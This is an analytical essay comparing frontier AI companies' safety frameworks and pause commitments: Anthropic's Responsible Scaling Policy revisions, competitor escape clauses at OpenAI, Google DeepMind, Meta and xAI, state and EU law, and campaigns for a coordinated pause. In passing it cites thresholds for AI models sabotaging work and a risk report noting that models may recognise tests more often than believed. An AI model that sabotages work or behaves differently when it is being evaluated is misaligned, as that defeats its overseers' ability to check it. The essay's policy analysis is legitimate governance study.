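Anthropic had also changed the standard shortly before applying it. Under version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, whereas Anthropic had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its restrictions) was more likely to cause this than theft. This argument is plausible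 for novices and biological weapons, but a company that can narrow a standard just before it has to meet it is less likely ever to have to pause.

More evidence did not settle whether the models were dangerous. The models passed most of Anthropic's quick tests, but these were too simple to prove much. Anthropic also supported a larger trial in a real laboratory, but its results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies end. In February 2026, nine months after Anthropic switched on the safeguards, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

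### What version 3 promises whatever competitors do

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. For each of four capability thresholds, it separates what Anthropic will do itself from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

| If AI can... | Anthropic plans to... | Every frontier developer should show that... |
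|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Its models do not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams to make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Apply protections of that strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | The same is true of well-resourced attackers, who would also struggle to steal its models |
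| Sabotage important work, because people rely on it and give it wide access | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | Its models will not carry out sabotage that permanently raises the risk of a catastrophe |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Try ambitious security projects, record all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish externally reviewed reports | Neither states nor its own staff, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

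None of Anthropic's own plans is a promise to pause. Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide standard for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee that it will. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not carry out its plans. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use. The 2026 rewrite affects the stronger safeguards that future models may need.

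Anthropic also removed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. Under version 2.2, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 uses the measure from the higher threshold, which is whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one.

In place of the pause promise, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must state how much risk remains after safeguards and why the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic publicly grades its own progress toward them.

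Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to cite low marginal risk as a reason to proceed when the total risk from AI is high. In that case it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. METR's clause also required a developer to be open about going ahead, but only after it had exhausted the alternatives.

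Outsiders can now see more than before, though mostly through Anthropic's own account. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the known flaws in its models' goals and behaviour are likely to cause little harm, and that severe hidden flaws affecting everything a model does are very unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

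Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one goal that the company met early. Anthropic wanted its own search for jailbreaks to match or beat the combined efforts of the hundreds of people who look for them for rewards. It built an automated system and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months before the deadline.

Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model (one that has reached the threshold for automated research) and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and sees an almost complete version of the report. Reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

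### What it promises about competitors

The policy's only remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A, and they apply in two situations. In a third, Anthropic promises to make an effort, but not necessarily to delay.

| Situation | Evidence needed | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and is well ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
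| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all those who have, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make such an argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it |

These promises leave out the situation Anthropic is most likely to face, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. In that case, Anthropic has no clear lead and cannot show that all its competitors are careful. A clear lead is likely to be rare because the leading developer changes so often. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

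The promises to delay also cover only highly capable models. Appendix A would not require a delay for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but could not greatly speed up AI research, even if Anthropic were years ahead.

The biggest change applies when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing. Under version 2, it had to pause in that case, because it could continue only if it could point to a competitor that was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3, it has to pause only if it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that all its competitors are careful. Both versions let Anthropic continue when a careless competitor is plainly close.

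The promise about careful competitors also has a weakness common to conditional commitments. If every developer adopted it and none was yet careful enough to trigger it, none would have to go first. Karnofsky does not expect the appendix to solve this problem. He describes it as a way of signalling intentions, with little potential for good or harm.

### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic revised version 3 four times between April and July 2026. The table lists the main changes in each version that affect when the company would pause or who could check its decisions.

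| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards are not ready, with an exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Same promise with a broader escape clause; no more fixed tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not withstand sophisticated insiders |
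| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | End of the general promise to pause; Appendix A on competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic may pause in other situations; new definition of automated research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of help with novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Higher bar for automated research; complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all with regular clearance |

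Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations that Appendix A does not cover. This corrects the impression that Anthropic had ruled out a unilateral pause, but it does not commit the company to pausing. Anthropic described the changes as mostly clarifications.

The changes to the threshold for automated research matter more, because the threshold determines when Appendix A can require a delay. Under version 3.1, a model reaches the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, provided automation is a plausible cause and could lead to further acceleration. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026)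 adds that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly.

Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year at its fastest. Without AI's help it would now grow only threefold a year, but with that help it still grows ninefold. Two years of threefold growth would multiply effective compute by nine, so AI has doubled the rate of progress, which could be enough to meet the threshold in version 3.1. Under version 3.4, growth would have to reach 81-fold a year, equivalent to two years at the old maximum. Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that AI that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere may not lead to that. The distinction is sensible, but it allows AI to take over a large part of the research before any promise to delay applies.

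In November 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Under version 3, reaching a threshold requires a delay only in the situations described in Appendix A.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*. He saw little sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

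Anthropic added that it had originally expected some later safeguards to be impossible for one company alone, and had hoped that clear evidence of danger would by then have persuaded governments to help. But the evidence was ambiguous, and US politics had turned against regulation. The think tank RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected this option because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

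Karnofsky gives the most detailed defence of the rewriting. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next important thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way for the company to have the required protection against states by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. By the previous section's estimates of competitors' progress, a pause of years would have given even the Chinese open-weight developers time to catch up.

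Karnofsky also argues that the promise discouraged honest assessment. Semafor called the old policy a "binary trigger", under which a model that reached a threshold could force the company to stop. The people deciding whether a model had reached the threshold worked for the company that might have to stop. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards would be strong enough in time. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he expected it to distort the company's Risk Reports if the promise remained.

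Karnofsky wanted the policy changed, which is a reason for some caution about his account, and he gives no example of a wrong decision. But the incentive he describes would exist at any company that decides whether its own models have triggered a pause and would lose business by pausing. Anthropic could have dealt with this by letting an outsider decide whether a model had reached a threshold, but it mainly chose to make reaching one less burdensome. Some of the incentive remains, because declaring a model highly capable can still require an outside review or, under Appendix A, a delay. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, and it has changed the definition of that term twice since February.

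Karnofsky's other main argument is about what he calls the "grey zone", the period when a developer cannot show that its model is safe but also cannot convince anyone else that it is dangerous. This period may be long, and the old policy would have required a pause at its start. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, such a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and make it easier for competitors to raise money and recruit staff. He also thinks a company in the lead is better placed to call for everyone to stop than one that has fallen behind.

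He does not rule out a unilateral pause. He has written a private document on when one might be right, but doubts that anyone could define those circumstances well enough in advance to promise one.

Karnofsky is less convincing when he denies that developers face a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that some companies close to the frontier would treat Anthropic's pause as an opportunity, but a competitor in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same. To show that developers could not agree to stop together, he would also have to show that these companies would rather everyone raced than everyone stopped. He chose not to name the companies, so outsiders cannot check whether they have that preference.

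Karnofsky considered having Anthropic keep the old promise and use the escape clause when the time came, but decided against it. He thought staff would have had two incompatible plans, one based on what was achievable and one on what would make the risks very low. He also thought that abandoning the promise at the last moment would teach other companies to drop their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

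### The charge of a broken promise

Not all critics disputed the competitive argument. Many objected that Anthropic had gained trust from a promise that it withdrew before keeping it required a sacrifice. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them. Other critics said that people had chosen careers partly because of the promise. These critics accepted that a new kind of policy would change, but had expected the changes to improve thresholds and safeguards, not remove the pause.

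Karnofsky replies that he always regarded the first version as something to improve on, and that people should judge a change by whether it improves the policy. That is reasonable for a technical standard, but less persuasive for a promise meant to hold when the company would prefer to break it, because a company in that position can nearly always find a reason to call the change an improvement.

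Futurism suggested a connection between the change and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Trump administration officials were reportedly threatening the company's $200 million Pentagon contract at the time, because it refused to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and it met none of the Pentagon's demands.

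Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewriting, then came to view it more favourably. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn more attention from the public, and perhaps from regulators, than a report admitting that the risks are high. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding new reports. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that it would not keep. They value the Risk Reports, particularly because the reports cover internal models.

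Even so, they think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability. Neither promise would have depended on competitors or cost very much. They add that if the company really believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

Anthropic has continued to hold models back since withdrawing its old promise. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, by October 2026, Amodei could point out that the company had withheld its Mythos model for four months. In November, it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News. These decisions do not show what Anthropic would do if waiting were much more expensive.

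### Was the old promise ever unconditional?

Whether the Responsible Scaling Policy is an unconditional commitment depends on the version. Version 1.0 was very close to one. It required Anthropic to stop if its safeguards were not ready, and the only known exception concerning other developers was for an extreme emergency, which did not include competition from an ordinary company, even a careless one.

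From October 2024 the promise was conditional, because Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was about to cross a threshold. Williams and Freund therefore conclude that all its commitments were "conditional in principle". That is correct for version 2 but too broad for the policy's whole history. Karnofsky also generalizes too far in stating that the RSP always contained language allowing Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, because the clause in version 1.0 required far more than that.

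Anthropic did not present the promise as conditional, even after it broadened the escape clause. Karnofsky accepts that readers could easily think the company had bound itself to pause alone, and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. Critics say Anthropic employees told them in conversation that the company had made such a commitment. In version 3.0, Anthropic describes the previous policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description fits the main promise but leaves out the escape clause.

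Anthropic never used the clause. It writes in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". So it withdrew the promise in the expectation that it would need an exception later. It did not need a clause about competitors to do this, since the board could change the policy at any time after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Karnofsky objects that changing the policy was far from easy and took him about a year of effort.

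## What other developers promised in Seoul and in their own frameworks

In May 2024, Anthropic and 15 other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the UK and South Korean governments. The commitments were similar to Anthropic's original promise, which was still in force. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and not to build or release a model whose risks it could not keep within limits. The text makes no exception for a company whose competitors are careless, but OpenAI and Google have since written frameworks that take competitors into account.

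### The Seoul commitments

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists nine American companies among the first signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Inflection AI. Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai also signed, as did Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government had added more signatories by February 2025. Zhipu.ai, which now calls itself Z.ai and makes GLM-5.2, is the clearest example of a less careful follower, but it made the same promise as the leaders.

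Each company was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless safeguards reduced it. It would then explain how it planned to stay below those thresholds, and would continue developing or deploying a model only if the remaining risk was below them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes the companies' commitment to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below the thresholds. Yoshua Bengio singled out the promise to halt when he welcomed the agreement.

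How much the Seoul commitment requires of a company depends on where the company sets its thresholds. The law firm Freshfields notes that each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable. The companies agreed to consult others, including governments, and to publish their thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 countries also agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds. The frameworks used in 2026 still rely on thresholds each company wrote for itself.

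The signatories also kept the right to change their approach as the science developed, as long as they published their reasons. A company that could not meet its threshold could therefore raise it, explain why and go ahead without breaking the agreement.

Nobody can penalise a signatory that does nothing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 published frameworks in late 2025, ten of them from the original 16 signatories. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, were not on the list.

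### When development would have to stop

The table compares the frameworks of four signatories. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, but in September it was still applying the April 2025 version.

| Framework | Promise about development | Promise about release | Trigger | If a competitor has weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Halt at the "Critical" level until it has specified strong enough safeguards | No release at the "High" level without sufficient safeguards | Stated abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, on three conditions |
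| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Continue only if the model's weights are secure enough | Release only if the remaining risk is acceptable | Stated abilities in weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research | Google may treat the risk its own model adds as low, and match others' security |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Continue at the "critical" level only if risks are acceptable | Release only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" | The model could contribute substantially to a defined catastrophe | No stated allowance in the risk thresholds |
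| xAI (June 2026) | Continue only if risks are acceptable | The same | xAI's judgement of the overall risk | No stated allowance in the test for acceptable risk |

OpenAI makes the most explicit promise to stop. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as "High" if it makes an existing danger much worse, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI can keep developing such a model under tight security. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger. For example, it might find unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

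OpenAI had not written that standard when it made the promise, as the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. If the promise is read literally, the company could end the halt by writing one. A stricter passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so OpenAI must have them working.

OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But in August 2026, when early evidence about Astra had already led it to pause some training, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company therefore had to decide what a Critical model needed when it already had one, which a policy written in advance should prevent.

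By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes both reviews as current practice, along with pauses in training when the company needs more time to meet its standards.

Google DeepMind promises less about development. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards against misuse only before outsiders get access to a model that could help people make weapons or attack computers. Until then, Google can keep training the model and using it internally. If a model could greatly speed up AI research, the framework also requires safeguards before risky internal uses, such as automating that research, but not before further training. Only inadequate security for the model's weights could delay a training run.

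Meta's current framework makes a weaker pause commitment than its predecessor. Under version 1.1, Meta was to stop developing a model that reached the critical level. Under version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta may continue development if it has put safeguards in place and checked that they work. A model can be critical before release if further development could itself contribute to a catastrophe.

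The broadest promise comes from xAI (2026), the maker of the Grok models. The company says it will proceed with development, release or use only if the risks are "acceptable", but it gives no figure for what is acceptable. The responses it lists are limiting some features to trusted users, adding controls and reassessing the risks, none of which requires it to stop work.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that company frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. An analysis of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the tighter security but found that the framework still depended on Google's own judgement. All four developers decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold and whether their safeguards are good enough, so outsiders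 would struggle to prove that a developer should have stopped.

### What a careless competitor would change

OpenAI has the most explicit escape clause. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this sentence, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

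The clause in the framework itself is both broader and more careful. It applies if a competitor develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and may then lower its requirements in that area only if:

- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
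- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shares information to support this claim.

Confirming the facts is feasible for a model on the market, because anyone can test it, but much harder for one that a competitor has developed and not released. OpenAI has complained that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If OpenAI takes the requirement to confirm the facts seriously, it could seldom use the clause in response to an unreleased model.

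Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions when its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, because the group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and any public evidence about their safeguards. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to this step. The group could therefore conclude that a weaker safeguard was sufficient because another company was already selling a dangerous model, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had relaxed anything.

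Google DeepMind takes competitors into account only in this less visible way. When deciding whether to release a model that could be misused, it considers what others already offer. If similar models are available with few safeguards, it treats the marginal risk of its own release as probably low. In one example in its framework, the competitor's safeguards are less effective than Google's, but the framework does not require this. Google can also accept weaker security for a model's weights if it at least matches the security of similar models elsewhere, so a competitor's poor security could remove the one obstacle to further training. Google reasons that such measures do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them.

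Meta's risk thresholds do not mention competitors, but the word "uniquely" might make them relevant. A model can be critical if its release could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that Meta cannot prevent. If a competitor already sells an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own does not uniquely enable the catastrophe. But "uniquely" may only mean that the catastrophe would be impossible without AI, in which case competitors make no difference.

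Most of these thresholds stay the same when competitors release dangerous models. OpenAI compares the help a novice would get from its model with the tools available in 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Meta with what would be possible without frontier AI. If ten companies already sold models that could coach novices in making biological weapons, an eleventh such model from OpenAI would still count as High, and OpenAI would still have to consider safeguards. The competitors' models could only affect how strong those safeguards had to be.

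### How escape clauses could set off a slide

Two developers with loose escape clauses could each use the other's weaker safeguards to justify weakening their own. Suppose developers A and B sell equally capable models, and each has promised to block 95 of every 100 serious attempts to get help with a weapon. Each may block fewer if the other does, as long as the number that gets through rises by no more than five. Attackers use whichever model is easier to misuse, so the weaker safeguards determine the overall risk.

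B releases a model in a hurry, and its safeguards block only 90 of 100 attempts. A cites B and lowers its own safeguards to block 85. B cites A and drops to 80, and A then drops to 75. The number of attempts that get through has risen from 5 to 25. After B's first mistake, each company followed its own rules and could truthfully say it was responding to the other.

Requiring developers to publish each change would not stop this, but it would let outsiders see it happening. The notices would be more useful if they had to name the competitor's model and the evidence about it. Readers could then see that A had relaxed its safeguards because of B, and that B was now relying on A's response. A clause could go further and bar a developer from citing a competitor's lowered safeguards if the competitor had lowered them in response to that developer's own reductions. OpenAI's clause has no such rule.

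Requiring developers to prove that the overall risk does not rise at all would stop the slide. A could drop from 95 to 90 without making attackers more successful, because they could already use B's model, but it could go no lower. OpenAI's condition is looser because it forbids only a "meaningful" increase, and it does not specify the starting point for measuring that increase. If five more successful attempts do not count as meaningful, and each developer compares the risk with its level just before its own change, every step in the example passes. If both must compare it with the original level, B's first step already adds the five attempts allowed, so neither can go below 90.

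A floor is easier to check. Under OpenAI's third condition, A would have to stay above B's 90, say at 91. If B had the same condition, it could not use A's 91 to justify going any lower, and the decline would end there. But the floor stops the decline only if both developers have it. If B had none, it could respond to A's 91 by dropping to 86, A could follow to 87, and B could then drop to 82. Both would keep getting less safe, even though A always stayed slightly safer than B.

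Even a floor that A and B both accept is only as high as the worst competitor's safeguards. If developer C publishes an equally capable model that blocks nothing, A and B could remove almost all their safeguards and still be more protective than C. Only a fixed minimum would prevent this. Checking the overall risk would not, if attackers could use C's model just as easily. Meta gives an example of a fixed minimum for models above its moderate level. On a test of biology questions that could help with weapons, at least 80% of answers must be refusals or otherwise safe, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods to bypass the safeguards. Meta can revise these figures, but a competitor's release does not change them automatically.

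The best clause for preventing a slide would therefore combine a fixed minimum with a limit on total risk measured from a stated date. Public notice would let outsiders check whether the developer was keeping to both. A developer that accepted this clause would sometimes have to hold back a model even though a worse one was already on sale, a situation that escape clauses are meant to avoid.

### What the law adds

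Since January 2026, breaking some of these promises has also been illegal in California. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

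SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore remove a promise to pause, release the model that the promise would have held back, and explain both afterwards. The law makes it risky to abandon a promise quietly, but has little effect on a developer willing to do so openly. It also does not prevent the slide in the example above, because a developer that uses an escape clause in its framework is still following the framework.

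A developer can also choose which of its promises to put in the legal document. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework is stricter in some ways. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also has no escape clause tied to competitors' actions. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high.

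But the legal document does not require OpenAI to halt development. It describes its top level for hacking ability in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, yet only the framework requires OpenAI to stop development at that level. California can probably hold OpenAI to its promise about release much more easily than to its promise about training.

New York nearly enacted a limit on deployment that companies could not rewrite themselves. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect in January 2027 and will require developers to publish their frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours,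 with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further than either state law, because it covers development. A company that signs it agrees to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. xAI's promise repeats the Code's wording almost exactly. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the EU's AI Act applies to all these companies, and following the Code is the simplest way to show they comply with the Act.

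Signatories that change their frameworks must record what they changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days. They must also check at least once a year whether they have kept to the framework. OpenAI's legal framework commits it to making and carrying out a plan to correct any failure it finds. Each company still defines acceptable risk for itself but must show that definition to a regulator.

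## Promises to stop if everyone else stops

The simplest conditional commitment is a promise to stop if every other developer stops too. None of these frameworks contains it. Chief executives have come closest to making this promise in interviews, and campaigners have spent more than a year trying to get them to make it formally.

### What the chief executives said

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he replied, as quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He had long hoped that researchers would take the last steps to AGI together in an international body like CERN, the physics laboratory.

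Hassabis then added a much wider condition than the one in the question. He said a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. He did not say whether other countries would also have to pause or only accept the standards. In 2023 he had opposed the Future of Life Institute's letter because he thought a moratorium would leave the outcome to "random actors" instead of a few leaders who knew each other.

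Hassabis and Amodei also shared a stage that week. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said that a "slightly slower pace" might be good but would require coordination. Amodei, who thought AI could surpass people at everything within a year or two, wished Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years were right. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, Amodei answered that he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He said that if the United States stopped selling those adversaries chips, the competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident the two of them could work it out.

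Amodei's condition required the US government to hold China back by restricting chips, after which the American companies would settle the pace among themselves. China would not have to agree to anything. He was also talking about slowing down, whereas Chang had asked Hassabis about a pause.

Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, which may be too pessimistic. If each of them really would keep to a slowdown that the others joined, they are in an assurance game, and the obstacle is their lack of confidence in each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July Altman too was talking about a need to slow down, and that there was a growing consensus that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

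That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that it asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The request did not commit the signatories to stop anything themselves.

### What campaigners asked for

In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. They wanted Demis Hassabis to promise publicly that his company would stop if all the others did. Guido Reichstadter, who was fasting outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanded that the company stop at once, whatever its competitors did. Neither company agreed.

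Trazzi's group, Stop The AI Race (2026), cited Hassabis's Davos answer as evidence that "public pressure works". The timing is consistent with that claim, but the hunger strike may have had little to do with his answer, since he was responding to a journalist and repeating a hope he had already expressed in public.

The group next organised a march in San Francisco on 21 March 2026, to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported dozens of demonstrators outside Anthropic, while Trazzi counted nearly 200 in all. The marchers asked Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk to promise that their companies would halt frontier development if all their competitors worldwide credibly did the same. Independent auditors would verify compliance. According to the invitation, Amodei had offered at Davos to meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause. He was more guarded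 in his session with Hassabis.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought the request was reasonable but very unlikely to succeed, and expected the protest mainly to raise awareness. He summed up the answers so far in the blog's *Open Thread 424*. Hassabis had informally agreed in principle, so the marchers left out Google DeepMind. Anthropic had expressed interest but stopped short of an explicit commitment in its new Responsible Scaling Policy.

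An informal answer satisfied the organisers only briefly. For a second march, on 11 July, they put Google back on the list, and the condition became that every other major AI company "(and China)" must stop. Trazzi (2026) pointed out in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that a chief executive who "expects" something has not committed to it. In September the group called on San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to enforce a pause in the city. That demand did not depend on other developers stopping, and a city could not have stopped work anywhere else.

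According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, Alexander has also asked Amodei whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included everyone who matters. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would not, and wants him to say so if that is the case.

Amodei's essay of November 2026 comes closest to answering whether he would pause if every other developer did. He gives three reasons against stopping or pausing: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. A pause by every developer in the world, including those in China, would remove only the first reason, so competition is probably not all that keeps him from pausing. In an earlier interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he put more weight on feasibility and called a pause "just not possible".

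### What a promise has to specify

A promise to stop if others stop is not binding unless it specifies the parties, the activity, the evidence required and a date. The table compares the two statements from Davos with the campaigners' demand in March.

| | Who else must act | What stops | Evidence | Date and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The whole world, at least on minimum standards | Development of bigger models | Not specified | Not specified |
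| Amodei | The US government, by blocking chip sales to China, then Google | Nothing, but progress slows | Not specified | Five to ten years of progress in place of one or two |
| Stop The AI Race | Every other lab in the world | Development of frontier models | Independent auditors | Not specified |

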